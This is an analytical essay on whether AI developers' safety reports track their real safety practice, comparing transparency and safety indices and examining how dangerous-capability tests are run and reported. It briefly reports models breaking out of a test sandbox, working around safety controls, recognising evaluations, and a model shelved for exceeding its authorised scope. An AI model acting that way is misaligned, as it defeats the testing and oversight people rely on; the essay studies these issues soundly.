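# Whether the Quality of AI Developers' Safety Documentation Tracks Their Safety Practice

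## What safety reports contain and why they might or might not reflect practice

A safety report is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's risks, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Developers call it a system card or a model card. Outsiders have few other ways to see what these companies do, and they often take a fuller report as a sign of a more careful company. Some organisations publish indices that score developers on how much they disclose. Whether that inference is sound depends on how closely the report reflects the company's safety practice, which is everything the company does to test, safeguard and govern its models, documented or not.

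The developer writes the report, often with contributions from outside testers, and normally releases it with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) bears the date 17 November, which is also the launch date in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sometimes the company names the people who stand behind the conclusions. When OpenAI (2025) introduced the report on its o3 and o4-mini models, it said that an internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results of the tests its safety framework requires. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risk levels trigger which safeguards or decisions.)

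Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a good example of a long safety report. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both. The card's table of contents runs to page 210. After a summary, the pages are divided as follows.

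| Chapter | Pages | Main matter |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, who ran the tests |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, overall alignment risk |
| Cyber | 14 | Hacking ability, strength of the safeguards against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
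| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model when it operates a computer, hidden malicious instructions |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Deception, honesty, ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's stated preferences and apparent distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, mathematics, science and office work |
| Appendix | 5 | Interview questions, blocked websites |

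Most tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, are dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Anthropic concluded that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new one. It held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous version's biological safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Outside evaluators also tested the model, and their findings informed the risk judgements and the decision to launch.

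### Completeness, accuracy and support

Calling a safety report "good" could mean that it covers a lot, that its statements are true, or that its evidence justifies its conclusions. A report can easily have some of these qualities without the others.

Completeness is the quality most people notice. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on a rival model, and complained that both companies mentioned tests without publishing the results. Page counts are only a crude guide to how much a developer tested, though. The June 2026 report on Anthropic's previous Fable and Mythos models had 319 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its September successor is about a third shorter, which doesn't mean that Anthropic tested a third less. A fifth of the September report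 describes how good the product is. Developers also divide their pages differently among topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has 28 pages on whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more careful measure. It scores 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, written by developers and outside testers, from 0 to 2 on each of nine items. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well at describing what the testers had evaluated (1.25), but badly at describing what access the testers had to the model (0.35) and how the company chose and paid them (0.15). The scores measure only how thorough the reporting is, so a report that openly states that nobody reviewed the tests, and gives a reason, earns full marks for that item. This is the right rule for scoring disclosure, but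 it means a company can score well by candidly describing poor practice.

Accuracy is harder for a reader to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the model was trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic then corrected this to say that the training data also included the public test puzzles. The error did little harm, because the published scores came from a separate set that the model had not trained on. But no outsider could have caught it, because only Anthropic had the training records. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took a day to remove a quotation that it had credited to the wrong model and to correct its account of an outside group's findings. Readers know of these errors because Anthropic keeps a public changelog, and a company without one may have made either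 fewer mistakes or more.

A complete and accurate report can still reach a conclusion that its evidence does not support. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company's policy associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, arguing that the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, and readers can at least compare the score with the company's reasons for discounting it.

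A sharper dispute followed the release of Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic judged that the model did not double the pace of the company's AI research, which would have crossed a threshold in its framework. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that the point estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 re-runs of the calculation came out at 2 or above. Those figures support the claim that doubling is less likely than not, but not much more. According to thezvi, Anthropic stated a day later, in a filing for investors, that it had met the threshold after all, because the rule also counts acceleration the company expects from future models.

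### What outsiders can see of testing, safeguarding and governing

Practice has parts too, and they differ in how far an outsider can check them.

Most testing of what AI models can do and how they tend to behave still happens inside the companies, as Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders see the results a developer chooses to publish and whatever its invited testers publish. They mostly cannot see elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Without that information, they cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a half-hearted attempt to test it.

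A safety report can mislead both its readers and the developer, even when the developer tests diligently and reports honestly, because different groups can get different results from the same model and because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress over its predecessor on OpenAI's own biology tests, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic acknowledged this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

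Safeguarding covers the measures that stop a model from doing harm: filters on requests, checks on who gets access, monitoring, and protection against theft. Outsiders can test some of these, because anyone with an account can attack them. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past the safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a domain, has found a weakness whether or not the developer's documents mention it. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claims that Fable 5.2 produces about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 and that its safeguards are as robust as before. Ordinary users can notice the drop in blocks, but checking the claim about robustness takes skilled attackers and time. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company monitors accounts or secures its servers.

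Outsiders can see a developer's written safety framework and its launches, but little of how it decides in between, including who may approve a launch, by what rule, and whether they follow that rule. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model's planned release in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems said the model had fallen short of the bar for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. The public learned that OpenAI has a bar and enforced it at least once, but the company's statement did not specify where the bar is or how close earlier models came to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply with their own frameworks.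 Most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

### Four ways documents and practice might be connected

Good safety practice may produce good reports, because a developer that doesn't test or monitor its models has no findings from either to report. Anthropic could disclose that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for testing, and read files outside it, because Anthropic had let the partner test the model and had taken the results seriously. It could also report that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs during internal use, because it was monitoring that use.

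Alternatively, writing the report may improve practice. A team drafting its chapter on safeguards might find that nobody has tried the standard attacks over a long conversation, and run them a week before launch. Staufer and colleagues designed their reporting template with a similar aim, to make it easier for testers to justify their choices and admit limits throughout an audit, not only at the end. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues class documentation, including system cards, as a risk governance practice, alongside incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Documentation records training data, design choices, intended uses, limitations and risks, and such governance gives an organisation the accountability and clarity it needs to make informed decisions about risk.

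The argument is sensible, but it is based on what documentation is for, not on measurements of what it has achieved. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to assess how new legal transparency requirements will affect practice or harm, and they cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

A third factor, such as funding, could also improve both a company's safety reports and its safety practice. Suppose a company raises a large sum and hires forty people for safety work, of whom thirty test models and ten write. Its testing improves and its reports grow, though neither change caused the other. An outsider could still use the reports as a rough sign of the testing, but a lawmaker could not improve the testing by requiring longer reports, because a small company ordered to write 200 pages would still lack the specialists, such as biologists, to run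 the tests.

Finally, the report may substitute for practice. A company whose customers want reassurance could describe in detail a monitoring programme whose alerts nobody reads. Staufer and colleagues point out that developers have a stake in favourable results and that companies in many industries have strong incentives to game their audits. Scholars of organisations call a lasting gap between formal policy and daily work "decoupling". Reporting can also displace practice without any intent to mislead, because the specialists who write the report are often the ones who would otherwise be testing, and their time before launch is limited.

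All of these could operate in one company at once. A strong biology team may write an honest chapter from its own results, while elsewhere the same document describes a review committee that has never refused anything.

### What would tell them apart

Testing whether safety reports reflect practice requires evidence independent of the reports: the results of attacks by outsiders, findings of inspectors with real access, or internal records that come out through courts or employees. Ratings that outsiders compile from published documents are unsuitable because they partly measure those documents.

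Given such a measure, the order of events would help show whether practice drives reports or reporting drives practice. In the first case, testing improves before the documents become fuller. In the second, a new duty to report should lead to better testing at the companies it covers and no change elsewhere. California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, comes closer to isolating the effect of reporting than the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the European code calls for evaluations and risk mitigation from the most advanced developers as well as documentation, so any improvement that followed could come from the documentation or from the other measures.

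If money and staff explain the link between reporting and practice, the link should shrink among companies with similar budgets, or among the models of a single company. Reporting does vary within a company. Staufer and colleagues gave scores of 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 to four documents that Google DeepMind, a well-funded developer, released within about a year. Researchers would next need an equally detailed measure of how well the company tested each of those models. If companies instead use reports as a substitute for good practice, the reports should get longer while the independent results stay the same.

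Comparing developers by their known failures can be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. A competitor that did not run such a test, or did not publish the result, would look better.

The small number of companies also makes it hard to test whether disclosure tracks practice. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A researcher could rank these companies by disclosure and again by practice, then compute a rank correlation, which measures agreement between the two lists on a scale from -1 to 1. With twelve companies, the correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with six it must reach about 0.89. These thresholds make no allowance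 for budget or size, and a list this short can hardly support such an adjustment. Extra documents add little, because successive reports from one company share authors, methods and long stretches of text. The companies are not independent of each other either, since the UK's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Misjudging one company can also change the result. If six companies are in the same order on both lists, moving the top one to fourth place on one list lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.66, below the 0.89 needed for significance.

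## Comparing transparency scores with safety ratings

Two sets of published scores make it possible to try this comparison. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a transparency score that rates how much a developer discloses, whatever the disclosure reveals. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, produces the AI Safety Index, a safety rating based on outside judgement of how well a developer manages risk. If fuller disclosure goes with better practice, companies that score high on one index should score high on the other. They generally do, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because FLI has to judge practice largely from what companies publish.

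### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, uses 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies and none for the others, so disclosing how much water the final training run used counts as much as evaluating the model's risks before release and publishing the results.

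The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and asked each to report on its flagship model, and seven did. For six more, the team compiled reports from public documents and used an AI agent to search the same sources for anything the researchers had missed. Two team members then separately scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies had a week to respond to their initial scores, and those that put more effort into the process tended to end up with higher scores.

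A developer can get full marks for a candid admission, as in the scoring by Staufer and colleagues. For example, a developer that trains its model on another firm's machines may not know how much energy the training used, but it can still get the point by saying so and naming the firm that holds the figure.

| Company | Model | FMTI score (of 100) | Points on risks and mitigations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
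| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average of 40.69.)

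The last column adds up five indicators on the model's risks and five on the measures taken against them. The total transparency score is a poor guide to how much a company discloses about safety. Writer's total is twice OpenAI's, yet OpenAI earns seven of these ten points and Writer four. Most of OpenAI's shortfall is in training data and computing power, where it gets at most 3 of the 34 points and IBM gets all of them. Companies have understandable reasons to keep quiet about those subjects, including copyright lawsuits and competition, and these reasons have little to do with how carefully they test for dangerous capabilities.

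The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (the paper's abstract gives 40). The researchers also changed the index substantially, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed much less than before. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were altered versions of older ones, and 55 were new. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for.

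The set of companies scored changed too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The four newly scored companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution in interpreting the fall in scores.

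However, some of the decline reflects a real drop in transparency. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. New questions probably don't fully explain why Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, since Amazon's fell by only two.

### How the safety rating works

FLI starts with the companies that have the most capable models, judged partly by a public leaderboard, and makes sure that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Summer edition, covers nine. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

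- Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current Harms covers results on safety benchmarks, the strength of safeguards, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks covers the companies' published policies, using indicators from the non-profit SaferAI.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
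- Governance and Accountability covers company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing covers openness about models, risks and incidents, along with voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Most of the evidence comes from public documents, including system cards, research papers and policies. FLI added benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided what mattered most. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

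| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
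| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A sentence in FLI's text gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+, but FLI's table lists a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed that the company was mediocre or disagreed about it. The FMTI team's scoring is much easier to check, because each point depends on whether a particular disclosure exists. But rating safety is harder than rating transparency, and a checklist would probably do it badly.

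These are the most recent editions to compare. The Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition in early December 2026. In October, Exame described FMTI as being in its third edition, from 2025.

### The correlation within FLI's grades

FLI's Information Sharing grade is a kind of transparency score, so the simplest comparison is between that grade and FLI's grades in the other domains. FLI converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B+ is 3.3, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. The nine companies rank by these numbers within each domain, and companies with equal grades share the average of the places they fill. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all have a D for Information Sharing and fill places five, six and seven, so each has rank 6.

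| Company | Rank, Information Sharing | Rank, Risk Assessment | Rank, Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| xAI | 6 | 5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Mistral | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

The rank correlation is based on each company's distance from the middle rank, 5, on both lists. Multiplying each company's two distances and adding up the products gives 50.5 for Information Sharing and Risk Assessment. Squaring the distances on each list and adding them up gives 57 and 53. The correlation is 50.5 divided by the square root of 57 × 53, or 0.92. For Current Harms, it is 47 divided by the square root of 57 × 58, or 0.82. With nine companies, a correlation needs to be about 0.70 to be statistically significant, so both are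 significant, though ties make this threshold approximate. These correlations, and all those that follow, are this reference's own calculations, not FLI's or the FMTI team's.

When the six companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ranked on their own, the correlation between Information Sharing and Current Harms drops to 0.32, far below the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six companies. The 0.32 depends on Mistral, which is at or near the bottom of both lists, and the correlation is exactly zero without it.

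Below the top three, a company's openness is a very weak guide to its Current Harms grade. Meta has the best Information Sharing grade of the six but only a D- for Current Harms, where FLI's reviewers counted a $375 million jury finding over children's safety against it. Z.ai and Alibaba disclose less than Meta but get a C- for Current Harms, and the reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected.

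### The companies on both lists

FMTI provides a better test because a different team produced it, without FLI's reviewers. Eight of FLI's nine companies also appear in FMTI. The ninth, Z.ai, did not respond when the FMTI team approached it under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Among the eight, the FMTI score has a rank correlation of 0.79 with FLI's overall score, slightly above the 0.74 required for significance with eight companies. The table gives the figures by domain, with and without the top three companies.

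| FLI grade | With FLI's Information Sharing, nine companies | The same, without the top three | With FMTI, eight companies | The same, without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.71 | -0.15 |
| Governance | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Risk Assessment | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.73 | -0.11 |
| Existential Safety | 0.84 | all F | 0.82 | all F |
| Current Harms | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
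| Information Sharing | | | 0.75 | -0.05 |
| Overall score | | | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The two instruments also cover different periods. FMTI scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, while FLI's evidence runs to June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December 2025, the same month as FMTI. For the seven companies that edition shares with FMTI, the correlation is 0.71, below the threshold of about 0.79 for statistical significance with seven companies. Most of the difference between the December and July correlations comes from xAI, which FLI ranked fourth in December and seventh in July, while FMTI ranked it joint last.

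FMTI's total score has a correlation of 0.79 with FLI's overall score. Most of FMTI's indicators have nothing to do with safety, but using only the ten points on risks and mitigations lowers the correlation to 0.68.

### Shared evidence

A safety rating built from published documents will agree with a transparency score partly because both draw on the same evidence. Suppose two companies run the same tests with the same care, but only one publishes the results. FLI's reviewers can credit only the tests they know about, so they will give the open company better grades for both Information Sharing and Risk Assessment. If nine companies had identical safety practices but published different amounts, the two grades would still agree very well.

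If disclosure and practice were unrelated and varied equally among companies, a rating that gave them equal weight would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with disclosure (1 divided by the square root of 2). If disclosure counted twice as much as practice, the correlation would be about 0.9. The real weights are unknown because FLI's reviewers chose their own, but a correlation of 0.92 could arise even if disclosure were unrelated to practice.

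FLI lists as a limitation that companies control what they disclose, which makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It also cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices entirely. For instance, FLI would like to assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, but they rarely reveal it, so FLI looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks.

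Some of FLI's safety indicators overlap with transparency scores because they measure disclosure by definition. FLI says that its Risk Assessment domain focuses on assessments a company has carried out, not on promises, yet one of the domain's six indicators rates how openly companies disclose and share their elicitation strategy. A company that worked hard at elicitation but kept its methods private would do badly on it. An indicator in the governance domain likewise rates how publicly accessible a company's whistleblowing system is. FLI also acknowledges that it based the weaker companies' governance grades largely on an absence of evidence.

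The survey adds to this problem. The five companies that answered it have the five highest overall scores. Answering let them describe practices that they hadn't published, and it is itself one of the indicators under Information Sharing. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The fall had other causes too. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had mass-produced sexual abuse imagery of children, and FLI had added an indicator on serious incidents since the previous edition. An outsider can't separate these effects using the published grades.

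If shared evidence explains much of the agreement, the correlation with Information Sharing should be highest in the domains that depend most on documents, and it is. The correlation is 0.98 for Safety Frameworks, where the reviewers grade published policies, and 0.95 without the top three. It is lowest for Current Harms, which relies most on evidence other people can observe, such as benchmark results and lawsuits.

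The FMTI figures do not fit this pattern, and they are the best argument for a real link. FMTI correlates most strongly with Current Harms, at 0.91, and the correlation is still 0.63 without the top three companies. FMTI counts disclosures, while much of Current Harms is based on benchmarks of how models behave, so the two have much less evidence in common. That makes this the cleanest comparison in the table, but the sample is tiny. With the five remaining companies, only a perfect match would be statistically significant, and the 0.63 comes mostly from Mistral and xAI being at the bottom of both lists. Current Harms is also a narrow measure of practice. FLI says to treat benchmark performance as a floor, and one reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

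### Two clusters and three missing companies

FLI's grades fall into two clusters, so the sample of nine companies is less informative than its size suggests. For Information Sharing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a B- or better, and the other companies have a D+ or worse. Any two rankings that put these three companies first will correlate strongly, even if they agree on nothing else. With the order within each cluster left to chance, the correlation would average about 0.68 for nine companies and 0.71 for eight. The correlation of 0.79 between FMTI and FLI's overall score is not much higher.

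So the correlations mostly show that three companies both disclose more and get better safety grades than the other six. Funding may contribute to both, since the three are among the best-resourced developers of frontier models. It can't fully explain the pattern, because Meta and Alibaba, two of the other six, are also wealthy. The three also face the most scrutiny and have worked with outside testers for longer, which may also matter.

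The comparison leaves out the three most transparent companies in FMTI, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, because FLI did not grade them. The eight companies on both lists have FMTI scores from 14 to 46, so the comparison can't show whether companies in the upper half of the scale are also exceptionally careful. Grades for the missing three could greatly change the correlation between FMTI and FLI's overall score. It would be 0.92 if FLI had placed them above all the others, in the same order as FMTI, and about -0.3 if it had placed them last.

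It isn't obvious where they would belong. FLI looks for companies at the frontier of capability, and these three mainly sell to businesses. IBM told the FMTI team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, which suggests it is far less powerful than the models FLI focuses on. A careful company might reasonably test such a model less for catastrophic misuse. IBM would probably get a low grade on FLI's indicators for doing so, but that would not mean it was careless.

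### Do measures of documentation agree with each other?

All of this assumes that a company has a definite level of transparency, which different instruments would measure in roughly the same way. FMTI scores and FLI's Information Sharing grades correlate at 0.75 across eight companies, but at -0.05 without the top three. DeepSeek, for example, comes fourth of the eight on FMTI, helped by publishing its model's weights and a fair amount about how it was trained, but FLI puts it in joint last place for Information Sharing. Half of FLI's ten Information Sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the European code of practice, answering FLI's survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company could publish everything about its models and still do poorly on them.

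The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) is closer to FMTI in its aims and builds partly on it. It measures how complete a model's documentation is, but weights the parts differently. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score and critical risks for another 20%, while indicators on the model's risks and mitigations make up 10% of FMTI. Language models score the documentation by consensus, which made scoring cheap enough to cover 50 models.

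xAI scores very differently in the Atlas and FMTI. In the Atlas, it is among the leaders with Anthropic and Microsoft, at around 80%, while most providers score below 60%. In FMTI, it ties with Midjourney for last place, with 14 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them.

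The different weights can't explain this. xAI earned none of FMTI's ten points on risks and mitigations, so giving those points more weight would push it further down. Timing may be part of the explanation. FMTI scored Grok 3, while the Atlas drew on documentation for later models, including Grok 4.1, and xAI may have started to publish more. Using evidence up to June 2026, FLI found that xAI had published a safety framework and some test results, but gave it only a D for Information Sharing and criticized large gaps in its risk assessment.

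The scoring method may explain the rest. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help gather evidence. It found much that the researchers had missed, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant to an indicator. The team had to check every item by hand, and often needed deep expertise to judge whether it was relevant. An automated scorer with the same weakness would give too much credit to any document with the right headings, regardless of the content under them.

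## Whether fuller reports reflect better testing

Outsiders learn about most of a developer's tests through a few numbers and a sentence or two of conclusion. To produce these, the developer chooses a test, decides how hard to push the model, records a score and judges what the score means. It can do any of these steps well or badly, and a long report may not show how well it did them.

### From a test to a published sentence

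The design of a test limits what it can detect. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave it to o3 as a multiple-choice test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this doesn't look like carelessness or concealment. But few readers would have known that the format could hide an improvement.

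Elicitation, including how many attempts the model gets, can change a score even more. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and about a 96% chance in thirty. A company worried about misuse has good reason to allow many attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. Developers allow different numbers. The evidence sheets in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index show that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 on single attempts at one large set of hacking tasks, OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 twelve attempts at its hacking challenges, and Meta reported results for its Muse Spark model using anywhere from one to thirty attempts.

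*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists several cases in which elicitation made a large difference. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, an increase over Anthropic's score ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models.

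Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show how much elicitation can matter, but not how often developers get it badly wrong. Anthropic also warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable to METR's, though it didn't explain why.

Readers need something to compare a model's score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemistry and biology results only with those of other Gemini models, and showed that it did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Google's numbers were the same in both cases, but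 being about as good as an expert suggests a very different level of risk from being slightly better than the last Gemini.

The company then has to decide whether the result is worrying. In 2025 OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Stein-Perlman pointed out that its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and that OpenAI never said what score would have been sufficient. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it no longer thought one of its biology tests could rule out dangerous capabilities, because the model's scores had got too close to the maximum. In its next report, on Claude 4, Anthropic said only that its models were below the threshold on that test, so someone who read only that report would not have learned of the problem.

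The published conclusion is usually broader than the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of a company stating that its model poses low risk to critical infrastructure. To assess that claim, readers would need to know the evaluation's scope, method and scoring criteria, and the scorers' qualifications. Typically, the company describes its method vaguely and all the testers work for it.

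The conclusion may also concern a slightly different model from the one the company tested. Google told FLI that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card did not mention them. It wrote this in a comment under a multiple-choice question, where it had ticked the option saying that it had described all such changes. FLI's evidence sheet includes the ticked option but not the comment. Changes this small probably didn't affect the risk, but the episode shows that a summary can omit a relevant fact even when the company has disclosed it.

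Finally, a model may behave differently in use than in tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. The problem is worse when models recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers narrow their published claims to account for this recognition. They would state in which direction it is likely to bias a result and by roughly how much or, if they can't tell, what further evidence would settle it. This would stop companies from claiming more than their tests can support, but it wouldn't improve the tests.

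### How much of this the reports include

Reed and two colleagues checked three safety reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests that they had all helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available at the time. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any test because some are alternatives to each other (for example, one set is for tests that people grade and another is for tests that a model grades). Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then all three authors settled disagreements together. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

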